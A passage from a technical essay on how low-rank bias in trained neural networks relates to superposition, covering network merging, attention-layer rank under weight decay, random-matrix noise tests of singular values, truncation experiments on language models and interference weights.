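| 111,000 | 1,000 | 333 | 1.0 |

The rank stops growing at 333 tasks, but nothing else special happens there. With 10,000 tasks, the first task's output can still be read fairly well if few other tasks are active.

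A second layer makes this much harder, because it applies all 10,000 tasks again to the interference outside the first task's directions. If nothing removes that interference between the layers, its total squared length grows from 30 to about 900. About 2.7 of this falls in the first task's outputs, which is more than the signal. Sharing across several layers therefore needs a nonlinear step between them that removes interference.

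Bushnaq and Mendel's 2024 LessWrong post, *Circuits in Superposition*, shows how to do this by packing many small networks into one large network. Each neuron of a small network is spread over several neurons of the large one, so that most of the interference averages out when the next layer recovers its value. If only a few small networks are active at once, a large network of width m can hold on the order of m²/r² small networks of width r, up to logarithmic factors. The interference in the table reaches the size of the signal at the same m²/r². This number also matches a count of the weights, since each small network has about r² weights per layer and the large one has m².

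For m = 1,000 and r = 3, this is about 111,000 small networks, compared with 333 if each used separate directions. Their combined rank would be about 333,000 if the layer were large enough. The construction sets the weights by hand, so it shows what a network can hold, but not what training finds. After training with squared error, the network with 50 neurons and 100 functions to compute left out half of the functions instead of sharing neurons among all 100.

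### Finding the pieces

Parameter decomposition tries to recover such pieces from a trained network. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues looked for pieces that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any one input and each as simple as possible, meaning low in rank. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey split each weight matrix into pieces of rank 1. For each input, a small learned function estimates how much each piece matters. Training then shrinks the unimportant pieces by random amounts and penalises any change in the network's output.

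The number of pieces can exceed the rank. In the toy autoencoder that stores five features as a pentagon in a plane, W has two rows, five columns and rank 2. We can write it as

W = w₁e₁ᵀ + w₂e₂ᵀ + … + w₅e₅ᵀ,

where eᵢ is the input with only feature i active. These are five pieces of rank 1, and an input with one active feature needs just one of them. The singular value decomposition also splits W into pieces of rank 1, but it gives only two, and an input with one active feature generally needs both. The requirement that few pieces be active on each input therefore removes most of the freedom in how to split a matrix.

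Both papers tested their methods on small models in which the right answer was known, including this autoencoder. In language models, the decomposition that Linsefors cites found fewer active components than MLP neurons. The components could still outnumber the rank of an MLP matrix, because the matrix typically has several times as many neurons as its maximum rank.

### Adding two trained networks

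If tasks occupy separate directions, we should be able to merge networks trained on different tasks by adding their weights. Kuzborskij and Abbasi-Yadkori (2025) tried this in *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*. They trained two networks separately on tasks whose inputs came from perpendicular subspaces and summed the weights matrix by matrix.

Each network had 100 input dimensions, two hidden ReLU layers of width 1,000 and 100, and a single output. Gradient descent ran for 100,000 steps with a step size of 1 and a weight decay of 0.0001. When the two networks had learned different tasks, their sum reached a low loss on both. The sum did badly when they had learned the same task, and it did much worse than the original networks when the weight decay was too weak.

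In the first layer it is easy to see why the sum works. Each gradient step changes a neuron's weight vector only along the training inputs, so apart from its random starting value, the vector stays in the subspace that those inputs span. Let W′ be the second network's first-layer matrix after t steps, W′₀ its starting value and x an input from the first task. For a network with one hidden layer and fixed output weights of total length at most 1, Kuzborskij and Abbasi-Yadkori proved that

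‖W′x‖ ≤ (1 − ηλ)^t ‖W′₀x‖ + ε/λ,

where ε is the largest inner product, in absolute value, between x and the second task's training inputs. If ε is zero, the second network eventually ignores the first task's inputs, so adding its weights does no harm.

This argument doesn't depend on low rank. The first-layer matrix could use every dimension of its own task's inputs, and the sum would still work. Weight decay matters because it erases the random starting weights, which respond to inputs of either task. With the experiment's settings, the factor (1 − ηλ)^t ends at about 0.00005. With a tenth of the decay it would be 0.37, which may be enough to explain why merging fails when decay is weak.

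The bound is also very sensitive to overlap between the inputs. At λ = 0.0001, the term ε/λ is 10,000 times ε. Two random vectors of length 1 in 100 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 0.1, which makes the bound about 1,000, too large to be useful. The experiments avoided this by making the tasks exactly perpendicular. The Fashion MNIST experiment, for instance, added 784 zeros after each image for one task and before each image for the other, and used a sample size of only 10. The measure of success was the loss on the training examples, not on new ones.

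Merging deeper layers also requires the two networks' hidden activations to be perpendicular, and low rank may help there. Kuzborskij and Abbasi-Yadkori state a theorem that these activations become perpendicular in deep ReLU networks, but their February 2025 proof contains a sign error. Since ReLU activations are never negative, the theorem would mean that no neuron is active for both tasks, which is the opposite of superposition. The proof treats the inner product between a layer's weights and the gradient of the unpenalised loss as nonnegative. Where training converges, that gradient equals −λ times the weights, so the product is negative unless the weights are zero. The case for merging deep networks therefore rests on the experiments.

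The stable rank of each matrix had fallen to a small value by the time merging worked. (The paper defines stable rank without the squares, so its figure is the square root of the one used here.) The paper reports that the summed network had about the same stable rank as each original network. Two equally strong tasks in completely separate directions would double the stable rank as defined here, or multiply the paper's measure by about 1.4, so either the match is rough or the tasks share some output directions.

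Merging shows that tasks with perpendicular inputs can be learned separately and then stored side by side. In the earlier arithmetic, this result applies to the first 333 tasks but not to the 334th.

### Several tasks in one network

Training one network on several tasks at once gives those tasks a chance to share directions. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* trained a two-layer transformer of width 128, with about 300,000 weights, on addition and multiplication modulo 97, and in some runs also on the sum of two squares. *Grokking* is when a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, quite suddenly, starts to answer new ones correctly. The transformer never generalised without weight decay.

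The study's evidence for tighter packing under stronger decay is a count of principal components, averaged over three runs:

| Weight decay | Components, two tasks | Components, three tasks | Steps until addition generalises (two tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6.3 | 4.3 | 13,000 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 16,000 |
| 0.3 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 28,000 |
| 0.2 | 7.7 | 5.3 | 45,000 |
| 0.1 | 8.3 | 6.0 | 98,000 |

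To get these numbers, the study saved the weights at up to 100 points during training and found the principal components of the path from the starting weights. It then rebuilt the final network from the leading components and counted how many it needed for accuracy to exceed 90% on every task.

This count measures the shape of the training path, not how much room the tasks take up. The total change in the weights is a single vector in a space of about 300,000 dimensions, so one direction along that vector would be enough to rebuild the network exactly. The study needed more only because it took its directions from the whole path, and a path that bends needs more directions to describe it. Runs with weak decay also lasted many times longer, which gave their paths more time to bend. If the count measured room, adding a third task should have increased it, but the count fell at four of the five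 decay strengths.

However, when the study kept only the 64 largest of the 128 singular values in the change to each weight matrix, accuracy dropped from above 99% to about 1%, which is chance. So a network with only two tasks seems to use more than half of the available rank, which is evidence against the idea that each task needs few directions.

These networks were fragile in general. Scaling the whole change up or down by 5%, which preserves its rank and directions, also reduced accuracy to chance. The truncation may therefore have failed simply because it disturbed the weights, and not because the smaller singular values held something specific.

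The study describes the tasks as both superposed and geometrically separated. Its evidence for separation is that the output layers of different tasks are nearly perpendicular, with cosines below 0.08. Independent random matrices of the same size typically have a cosine of about 0.01, so the near-perpendicularity is weak evidence that training separated the tasks.

Fine-tuning gives much better evidence, at a much larger scale, that a task can be learned using few directions. *LoRA* (Hu et al., 2021) adapted GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, to new tasks by adding low-rank matrices to its frozen weights. Ranks in the single digits were enough to match ordinary fine-tuning on the paper's tests. The method imposes the low rank, so its success shows that low-rank changes are enough, not that training tends to produce them. It also starts from a model that already has most of the features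 the new task needs, and learning those features from scratch may take far more directions.

### Rank that grows during training

A matrix can also be low-rank early in training and high-rank later. *Transformers Learn through Gradual Rank Increase* (Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues, 2023) studies the difference between a transformer's current and starting weights. It proves that this difference gains rank in stages, by at most one per stage, for attention layers with diagonal weight matrices and very small starting weights. The mechanism resembles the one in two-layer linear networks, because attention also multiplies pairs of weights.

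The theory assumes diagonal weight matrices and starting weights near zero, and real transformers have neither. Boix-Adserà and colleagues still found that in ordinary vision transformers the rank of the change in the weights grew gradually during training, though without the sharp stages the theory predicts.

On this account, low-rank bias determines the order in which a network learns directions, and the data and the length of training determine how many it learns. A network could then add one strong direction at a time and still finish with full-rank weights. This fits the linear theory, in which small initial weights without weight decay delay the weaker singular values but don't remove them. The account would not explain weights that are still low-rank after a long training run.

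### When layers add up

Low-rank bias and superposition can also coexist when each layer has low rank but the whole network doesn't. This depends on how the layers are connected. If each layer's output is the next layer's only input, all information has to pass through every layer, so the layer with the lowest rank limits the whole network. For example, ten linear layers of rank 100 in a row have a combined rank of at most 100. With skip connections, the layers add their outputs to a shared stream, and ten layers of rank 100 could together write to 1,000 linearly independent directions.

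The strongest theorem on low-rank layers covers the case without skip connections. Jacot (2023), in *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features*, considers deep networks with a ReLU or leaky ReLU that represent a function with close to the smallest possible total squared weight. Suppose the function's Jacobian has rank r at some input. If the total squared weight is at most rL + c, then the squared distances between the layers' weight matrices and matrices with exactly r singular values of 1 and no others add up to at most

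c − 2 log(product of the nonzero singular values of the Jacobian at that input).

This total doesn't grow with depth as long as c stays the same. If the total is 10, the average squared distance per layer is 0.1 with 100 layers, so most layers have almost exactly rank r. With 10 layers the average is 1, as large as one of the singular values the layer is supposed to keep, so the theorem only weakly limits how far the layers are from rank r.

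The reason is that an extra layer adds the least to the weight penalty where the activations have the fewest dimensions. A layer that passes on r dimensions unchanged needs r singular values of 1, which adds r to the penalty. A deep network can therefore keep the penalty low by compressing its input in the first few layers, passing r numbers through a long middle section, and expanding them again in the last few layers. The middle layers can also stretch a direction gradually. To stretch it 100-fold over 25 layers, each layer needs a singular value of only about 1.2.

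Jacot observed this structure in a network with 13 layers of width 100, trained on 500 examples of a rank-4 function with 50 inputs and outputs. The activations in the middle layers were approximately rank 4. In a later experiment, Jacot trained a network with 25 layers of width 200 on a problem that looks high-dimensional but depends on two quantities, and two singular values stood out in the middle layers. On another rank-2 problem, networks that were too shallow ended with too high a rank, and training drove the weights to zero in networks with more than 25 layers.

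A network with low bottleneck rank can still represent many features. Suppose a network must reproduce d features, of which at most k are active at once. Any two such inputs differ in at most 2k features. Almost every matrix with 2k rows maps every nonzero difference of this kind to a nonzero vector, so 2k dimensions are enough to distinguish these inputs, and a piecewise linear decoder can recover them. The bottleneck rank is therefore at most 2k, however large d is. For 5,000 features with at most 20 active, the bound is 40. If training reached such a solution, low-rank bias would itself cause superposition.

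Training may not find such a solution, because a decoder that separates so many combinations in so few dimensions may have to be very steep. Jacot showed that steepness increases the weight norm, and that the norm needed to squeeze data through a single dimension grows with the number of examples. In these experiments, gradient descent sometimes fitted the data with more dimensions than the true function has, but never with fewer, even when solutions with fewer dimensions have the smallest weights in theory. But the experiments used functions of a few continuous variables, so they don't test the case that matters most here, which is many sparse features.

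### Attention, MLP layers and embeddings

Large language models have skip connections, and their attention layers are the clearest example of low-rank parts with a high-rank sum. An attention layer has several *heads*, which each copy information from some tokens to others. The product of a head's key and query matrices, W_KᵀW_Q, determines which tokens it reads. The product of its output and value matrices, PW_V, determines what it copies. Both products have a small inner dimension, which limits their rank by design. In Llama 2 7B, for example, the width is 4,096 and each layer has 32 heads with an inner dimension of 128. Each head can write to at most 128 independent directions, but the 32 heads together can write to all 4,096.

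Weight decay can lower the rank of each head further, because these matrices multiply each other directly. For two such factors, the penalty equals the nuclear norm of the product once the factors are balanced (W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ). Kobayashi and colleagues proved that training brings about this balance by itself. Under gradient flow, the effects of the loss on W₂ᵀW₂ and W₁W₁ᵀ are identical and cancel in the difference, which leaves only the decay:

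d/dt (W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ) = −2λ (W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ).

The imbalance therefore shrinks as e^(−2λt) for any loss, even when training is far from converging. This matters for language models, which usually stop training long before they converge. With a step size of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, the imbalance would halve about every 12,000 steps. The proof doesn't fully carry over to AdamW, but the imbalance also shrank in a small transformer trained with AdamW, and it shrank faster with stronger weight decay.

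Kobayashi and colleagues then trained language models with 125 million weights on 10 billion tokens, varying weight decay only in the attention layers. They measured rank as the share of singular values needed to reach 95% of their sum. Stronger decay lowered this share sharply for both products, and even the common value of 0.1 lowered it noticeably. A vision transformer behaved similarly.

The lower rank hardly affected performance. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. With an MLP decay of 0.1, perplexity was 11.72 with no attention decay, 11.67 with an attention decay of 0.1, and 11.70 with 0.25. The standard errors were about 0.03. Decay in the MLP layers mattered more. With an attention decay of 0.1, raising the MLP decay from 0 to 0.25 lowered perplexity from 11.92 to 11.52.

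Only the finished weights were available for Llama 2 7B. The factors in its attention heads were mostly balanced, as the theory predicts, and the penalty almost equalled the nuclear norm. This is good evidence that there was pressure towards low rank during training, but not that the products ended up with low rank, because factors can be balanced at any rank.

More recent results suggest the effect is modest at ordinary settings. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, trained models with up to 4 billion weights at different decay strengths. The usual decay of 0.1 left the attention products near full rank, while a decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the key–query product. The two studies used different models and training lengths, which may explain why their results at 0.1 differ.

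Strong decay also didn't seem to leave these models short of useful features. Han and colleagues fine-tuned them on a range of tasks and found that a decay above 0.1 during pretraining gave better results. Among models trained on 20 tokens per weight, the best value for reasoning tasks was 1.0, the same strength that halved the key–query rank. Stronger decay also made categories of input easier to separate with a linear classifier. These results show that low-rank attention can occur alongside better performance, but not that it caused the improvement, since decay acts on all layers at once.

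MLP layers are different because a nonlinear function separates their two matrices. Consider a ReLU neuron with input weights a and output weights b. Doubling a and halving b leaves the neuron's contribution unchanged, so the smallest penalty for that contribution is ‖a‖‖b‖, by the same argument as for two numbers with a fixed product. Weight decay then penalises the sum of these products over all neurons, which Jacot notes favours using few neurons. But those neurons can still use many directions. If decay switched off 3,000 of 4,000 neurons in a layer with 1,000 inputs, the input weight matrix of the remaining 1,000 could still have full rank.

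Kuzborskij and Abbasi-Yadkori examined six pretrained language models with 110 million to 6 billion weights and found stable ranks far below the matrix dimensions in both attention and MLP layers. But we can't tell from a low stable rank how many directions an MLP layer uses.

There is less reason to expect low rank in embeddings, the matrices of token vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues confirm that, in a linear model, weight decay on a single matrix leaves its rank unchanged. An embedding isn't a complete model, but it has no partner matrix of the kind that produces low rank inside an attention head. Measured overlaps between token vectors in real language models also suggest that the vectors spread over most of the available dimensions.

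## High rank as noise, and why singular values cannot settle it

Trained weight matrices usually have full rank, even when their stable rank is low. One explanation is that training learns a low-rank matrix and the other directions contain only noise, such as leftover initial weights or random errors in small-batch gradients. If so, a network's features would have to fit into the few directions with large singular values.

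Leftover starting weights can't fully explain high rank in models trained long enough with weight decay, because decay erases those weights, as it did for unused tokens in OLMoE. Noise from recent gradient steps would still remain, which raises the question of whether a matrix's singular values can show which part is noise.

### How noise looks in a spectrum

Large random matrices have predictable singular values. If the entries of an m × m matrix are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/m, its singular values fill the range from 0 to 2, known as the *bulk*. Their distribution follows a fixed curve, the Marchenko–Pastur law.

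Now add a learned part θuvᵀ, where u and v are directions of length 1 and θ is the strength. A theorem by Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, implies that for large m the largest singular value of the sum is

θ + 1/θ if θ is above 1, and 2 otherwise.

The theorem also gives the cosine between the top singular vector and the learned direction, which is √(1 − 1/θ²) above the threshold and 0 below it.

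| Strength θ | Largest singular value | Cosine with the learned direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 2.01 | 0.42 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.94 |

A singular value above 2 is therefore evidence of learning, and its singular vector points roughly in the right direction. When the learned signal is below the threshold, the top singular vector is unrelated to what the network learned. The other singular vectors don't help either, at least for symmetric matrices, where *On the phase diagram of extensive-rank symmetric matrix denoising beyond rotational invariance* (2024) describes all eigenvectors as having a vanishing overlap with the signal. If the noise has standard deviation s instead of 1/√m, the threshold is s√m, which is half the largest singular value of the noise.

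### Features below the threshold

A direction can be too weak to stand out in the spectrum but strong enough for the network to use. Suppose m = 1,000 and θ = 0.5. An input of length 1 along v produces an output of 0.5 along u, plus a random vector of length about 1. The random vector is spread over 1,000 dimensions, so its component along u is only about 0.03. A later layer that reads along u receives a signal 16 times as large as the noise. With ten such features active, each signal is still about five times the noise.

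Many features can go undetected in this way. A hundred perpendicular features of strength 0.5 would raise the sum of the squared singular values by only 2.5% and move the edge of the bulk from 2 to about 2.030. Researchers usually don't know the true variance of the noise, so they fit the curve to the variance of the matrix itself, which would put the fitted edge at 2.025. The difference between the fitted edge and the actual one is smaller than the random variation in the largest singular value of a matrix this size, so the hundred features would look like slightly stronger noise.

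The threshold of 1 also holds only when there are few signals. Forner, Maloney and Rosenow (2025), in *BBP Phase Transition for an Extensive Number of Outliers*, studied signals of equal strength whose number is a fixed share of the rank. Noise spreads their singular values into a second bulk, which separates from the noise bulk only above a higher threshold. For a square matrix and a small share, the squared threshold rises by about 2.4 times the cube root of the share. If 1% of the directions carry signals, the threshold is about a quarter higher. So the more features a matrix holds, the stronger each must be for the test to detect them.

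### A full code with equal singular values

The noise test depends on finding a few unusually large singular values, but superposition can make all the singular values equal. For the toy autoencoder's pentagon, both nonzero eigenvalues of WᵀW are 2.5, so both singular values of W are √2.5, or about 1.58. More generally, if d unit vectors form a tight frame in m dimensions, all m singular values equal √(d/m).

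A wide random matrix has nearly equal singular values too. If its columns have length about 1, the same theory puts the singular values between √(d/m) − 1 and √(d/m) + 1.

| Features per dimension | Tight frame | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.58 | 0.58 to 2.58 |
| 32 | 5.66 | 4.66 to 6.66 |
| 100 | 10 | 9 to 11 |

As superposition becomes denser, the two spectra become harder to tell apart. A network may not need a tight frame, since random directions keep interference low enough for many purposes. A matrix of random feature directions has exactly the spectrum of noise, because it is a random matrix. The test would detect no learned structure in it, even if every column represents a feature that the rest of the network can read.

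In such a matrix, each feature acts as noise that helps hide the others. The theorem's threshold for wide matrices implies that a feature stands out only if its direction is more than √(1 + √(d/m)) times as long as the others. With 100 features per dimension, it would have to be 3.3 times as long.

#### Singular vectors as candidate features

Equal singular values also leave the singular vectors undetermined. The singular value decomposition writes W as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain the singular vectors and Σ contains the singular values. For the pentagon, rotating the columns of U and V by the same angle leaves the product unchanged, so any perpendicular pair of axes in the plane can serve as singular vectors. No two of the five feature directions are perpendicular, so at most one axis can line up with a feature, and only by chance.

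Slightly unequal lengths among the feature directions determine the singular vectors but don't make them more informative. If we lengthen the first feature's direction by 10%, the singular values become 1.65 and 1.58, and the top singular vector points along that feature. The other singular vector matches no feature. If we instead lengthen two neighbouring directions equally, the top singular vector lies halfway between them. In a pentagon, that line also runs through the opposite feature, whose length has not changed, so someone who treats singular vectors as features would pick out the wrong one.

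Under strong superposition, singular vectors cannot match features one to one, whatever the singular values are. A matrix of rank r has only r pairs of singular vectors, which are perpendicular by definition, while the features outnumber r and overlap. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) gives a one-dimensional example in which a network has to double two features that point in opposite directions. A single weight of 2 doubles both, so one singular vector serves two features.

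#### Why a network can survive truncation

*Truncation* tests whether small singular values matter by setting them to zero and measuring the damage. But a network may tolerate truncation even if it uses every direction. Suppose a layer stores features along random directions in 1,000 dimensions, and we remove 500 of those dimensions. Each feature shrinks to about 71% of its length, and the typical cosine similarity between two features rises from 0.032 to 0.045. The features interfere more, but none is lost entirely. If few features are active at once, the network's loss may hardly change.

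The damage is much greater in very small codes. If we keep only the axis along the pentagon's first feature, its two neighbours project to the same point, so no decoder can tell them apart.

### Experiments that remove small singular values

#### Evidence for noise

Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, removed the smaller half of the singular values from every matrix except the final layer's in an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recogniser and a transformer language model trained on Wikipedia articles. All four networks stayed close to their original loss, and keeping only the smaller half instead worked worse. This fits the earlier finding that large singular values grow first and fastest, and it is the broadest evidence that the small ones are dispensable.

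However, removing the smaller half of the singular values changes a matrix less than it may seem, because even in a square matrix of pure noise, that half contributes only about 11% of the squared Frobenius norm. The average loss is also a poor measure of performance on rare inputs.

Truncation can even improve a model. In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) truncated individual weight matrices in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights. On CounterFact, a set of questions about facts, the best truncation raised accuracy from 13.1% to 24.0% without retraining. Most of the gain was on facts that were rare in the training data. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the small components had been obscuring facts the model had learned only weakly.

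They chose the matrix, the layer and the amount of truncation by searching for the highest accuracy on a separate part of the same dataset. Truncating the MLP matrices of early layers generally made the model worse. The gain was much smaller for the language model Llama 2 7B, whose accuracy rose from 35.6% to 37.6%.

The removed components were not random. When Sharma and colleagues kept only those components, GPT-J answered with common words such as "the", or with wrong answers of the right type, such as the wrong language when asked for someone's mother tongue. Removing them raised GPT-J's perplexity on its training data from 4.8 to 4.9 or 5.0, depending on the matrix, so they helped it predict ordinary text even though they interfered with these questions.

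#### Evidence for rare knowledge

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found that truncation removes memorised text. They tested the 7-billion-weight language model OLMo-2 on passages it could continue word for word. After they truncated the MLP matrices in one layer, the model recited 3.0% of the passages from its training data exactly, down from 99.9%. For famous historical quotations, the share fell to 17.5%. Truncation also made the model worse at predicting other text, raising its perplexity from 19.0 to 22.5.

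Merullo and colleagues also divided up the weights by *curvature*, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights change in a given direction. They estimated it from each matrix's inputs and the gradients at its outputs, averaged over about 20 million tokens. Directions that many inputs use have high average curvature. A memorised passage depends on directions that few other inputs use, so their average curvature is low even though the passage itself is very sensitive to them.

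Removing the low-curvature components from three layers reduced recitation about as much as truncation did. It also affected other tasks to very different degrees:

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text provided | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic-heavy mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

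Rare facts suffered most. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%, while common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few percentage points. (The order of relations from rare to common is approximate, because it comes from an earlier OLMo model with different training data.)

This is the best evidence that some apparently unimportant directions hold rare knowledge. It applies only indirectly to small singular values, because the edited matrices keep their full rank and Merullo and colleagues reported the task results for the curvature method. Singular values were worse than curvature at separating the components that respond to memorised text from the rest. In one layer of OLMo-2, inputs from memorised text were on average 23% stronger than other inputs along the lower half of the curvature directions, and weaker along the top tenth. The singular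 vectors showed no such consistent pattern, and in the last layer even the top tenth responded more to memorised text.

The results for rare facts and for GPT-J can both be true, although they seem to conflict. A matrix can store rare facts in its small components even if removing those components improves the model's answers to some questions. Sharma and colleagues looked for the truncation that most improved answers to a particular kind of question, so they would find cases where a rare fact is stored in the large components and other components mask it. Merullo and colleagues instead chose their edit to erase recitation.

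Whether memorised information counts as noise also depends on how useful it is. In the same study, Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier on data in which 10% of the images had random labels. After they truncated two of its layers, the classifier reproduced 3.5% of the random labels, down from 81.6%, while its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 67.8%. The small components held learned information, but it was useless for new images. Yunis and colleagues trained one network on the true labels of CIFAR-10 and another on random labels. Both fitted their training data perfectly, but the inner layers of the network trained on random labels had much higher rank. Memorising unrelated facts therefore seems to need more directions than learning a shared rule, so high rank can be a result of learning.

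#### Small outliers and useful random matrices

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, applied the noise test to the language models BERT, Pythia with 410 million weights and Llama 3.1 8B. The query, key and value matrices had many singular values above the bulk. Some matrices also had singular values below it. This is possible when a matrix isn't square, because the bulk then starts above zero.

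Singular vectors with singular values above or below the bulk lined up with the directions along which the layer's inputs varied, while those inside the bulk mostly did not. This helps explain how a small singular value can matter, because a direction's effect on the output is its singular value multiplied by the strength of the input along it. A singular value of 0.5 with an input of 10 contributes 5, whereas a singular value of 2 with an input of 0.1 contributes 0.2.

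Staats and colleagues then removed a tenth of the singular values at a time from all matrices of one type in Pythia. Removing the largest tenth did the most damage. But in the matrices that lead into and out of the MLP neurons, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than removing tenths from the middle of the spectrum. Usefulness in these matrices therefore does not decline steadily from the largest singular values to the smallest.

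Staats and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values from nearly all matrices before fine-tuning had no clear effect on the final accuracy, but removing them afterwards caused a sharp drop. They concluded that small singular values become important mainly through fine-tuning, and that this explains why Sharma and colleagues could remove them from models without harm. The comparison is not quite fair, because a model truncated beforehand can repair the damage during fine-tuning. Their results for Pythia also show that small singular values can matter without fine-tuning.

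The attention-output matrices, which write the results of attention into the residual stream, mostly stayed within the noise curve. Removing their largest singular values still raised perplexity considerably, so a matrix can look random and still matter to the model's performance. Even an untrained random matrix can be useful, because it copies its input to random directions that later layers can learn to use.

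In an experiment in the paper's appendix, Staats and colleagues trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, one normally (53.5% accuracy) and one with its first two layers frozen at their random starting weights (46%). They then removed singular values from the first two layers of each until the sum of those remaining was a fifth of the original. The normal network still scored about 50%, but the one with frozen layers fell to chance. Everything removed from the frozen layers was random noise, yet the later layers had come to rely on it. Weights can therefore be noise in the sense that they were not learned, and still be needed.

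### Interference weights

Some of what looks like noise may be neither random nor useful. We can describe a network by the effect of each feature on every other feature. Olah and colleagues call these effects *virtual weights*, and call the unwanted ones *interference weights*. In the toy autoencoder, the virtual weights are the entries of WᵀW, and the interference weights are the off-diagonal ones. The pentagon has twenty of them. The task doesn't require them, but five features can't share a plane without interference.

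Removing the interference weights would increase the rank, unlike removing random noise from a low-rank signal. The pentagon's WᵀW has rank 2, and setting its interference weights to zero gives the identity matrix, which has rank 5. Here the network approximates a high-rank table of connections with a low-rank one, and the interference weights are the error in that approximation.

Olah and colleagues trained toy autoencoders with 100 features in 20 dimensions from different random starts. The useful weights were positive every time, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in another. The interference weights therefore look random across networks, even though each network's feature directions determine them exactly. In a more complicated toy model, useful and interference weights had overlapping sizes, so a size cutoff couldn't separate them. Olah and colleagues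 describe these results as preliminary.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a trained transformer. Their model had one layer, a width of 256, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and about 2.9 million weights. They replaced the MLP neurons with 4,096 features from a *transcoder*, a network similar to a sparse autoencoder but trained to predict a layer's output from its input. There were about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs, more than a hundred times the number of actual weights.

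One example doesn't depend on the transcoder. On the direct path from input token to output score, the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions". In the training data, "utions" never follows "IN", so this weight makes a prediction worse whenever it affects one. Other parts of the model usually outweigh it, and its effect on the output was about a thousand times smaller than that of the strongest connections from "IN".

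Turner and colleagues measured each virtual weight's *effectiveness*, which is how much it changes the model's output, and its *helpfulness*, which is how much the loss rises without it. Large weights were not reliably helpful. Nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful, while those in the middle range of effectiveness were a mix of helpful and harmful. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07.

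Much of the remainder was useful. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 48% lowered the loss on average, though many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Using a stricter count, Turner and colleagues still estimate that tens of millions of virtual weights were helpful, several times the number of actual weights in the model. About 2.4% of the virtual weights in the sample accounted for 90% of its total benefit.

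The harmful weights may not all come from superposition. The model trained without weight decay, and its loss was still falling when training stopped, so some of them could be left over from the random starting weights. But the direct path leaves little room to avoid interference. Its 4,096 × 4,096 table contains about 17 million virtual weights, which the model produces from two matrices with about 2 million weights in total.

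This table has rank at most 256, so every connection in it is a sum over the same 256 or fewer singular directions. That includes both the useful connection from "IN" to "E", which helps the model complete "ACETYLCHOLINE", and the harmful one from "IN" to "utions". Removing a direction changes both, so truncation can't remove the interference and leave the useful connections intact.

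## Where the low-rank theorems stop applying

Low-rank bias and superposition would not conflict if they arose in different situations. On this view, an implicit bias only determines which of several equally good solutions training reaches. When features outnumber dimensions, there are no equally good solutions to choose between, because every dimension lost makes the network less accurate. The loss then determines the rank, and superposition belongs to a regime that norm-based biases don't describe.

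### Ties and near-ties

This argument applies exactly to a linear readout. Its total squared error is at least (d − r) times the variance of one feature, so each lost dimension raises the minimum error by one feature's variance.

With a ReLU, losing a dimension raises the loss much less. In the toy autoencoder, loss falls as 1/m when the width m is above the critical width, and limiting the rank to r has the same effect as narrowing the layer to r dimensions. Reducing the rank from 1,000 to 999 therefore raises the loss by only 0.1%, and reducing it to 900 raises it by 11%. Even a weak preference for low rank could outweigh these increases.

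Exact ties are also possible when features outnumber dimensions. A network can fit sixteen mutually exclusive classes perfectly at rank 15, 8, 4 or 2, and depth then favours the lower ranks. The argument therefore requires a large number of features, many of them active together, and a simple readout.

Weight decay can break near-ties because it trades accuracy for smaller weights. In the tied autoencoder it doesn't favour dropping a dimension, since the penalty depends only on the lengths of the feature directions. It does favour lower rank in attention layers, where Kobayashi and colleagues found that it reduced the rank of the attention products while perplexity hardly changed, so language models do have near-ties, at least in attention.

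Stopping training early can have the same effect. If a two-layer linear network starts with small weights and training stops as soon as it has learned the larger of two singular values, the network is close to rank 1, although rank 2 would fit better. When training time is limited, an implicit bias therefore affects how well the network fits the data, as well as which of several equally good solutions it reaches.

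### Exact ties that norms and ranks fail to settle

Even when many solutions fit perfectly, the usual theories don't always predict which one training reaches. In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, Razin and Cohen (2020) studied a linear network trained to complete a two-by-two matrix with rows (x, 1) and (1, 0), where x is the missing entry. Every choice of x fits the three known entries.

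The determinant is −1 for every x, so the two singular values multiply to 1. As x grows from zero, one grows and the other shrinks, so every norm increases while the effective rank falls from 2 towards 1. A bias towards small norms would therefore keep x near zero, while a bias towards low rank would make x as large as possible.

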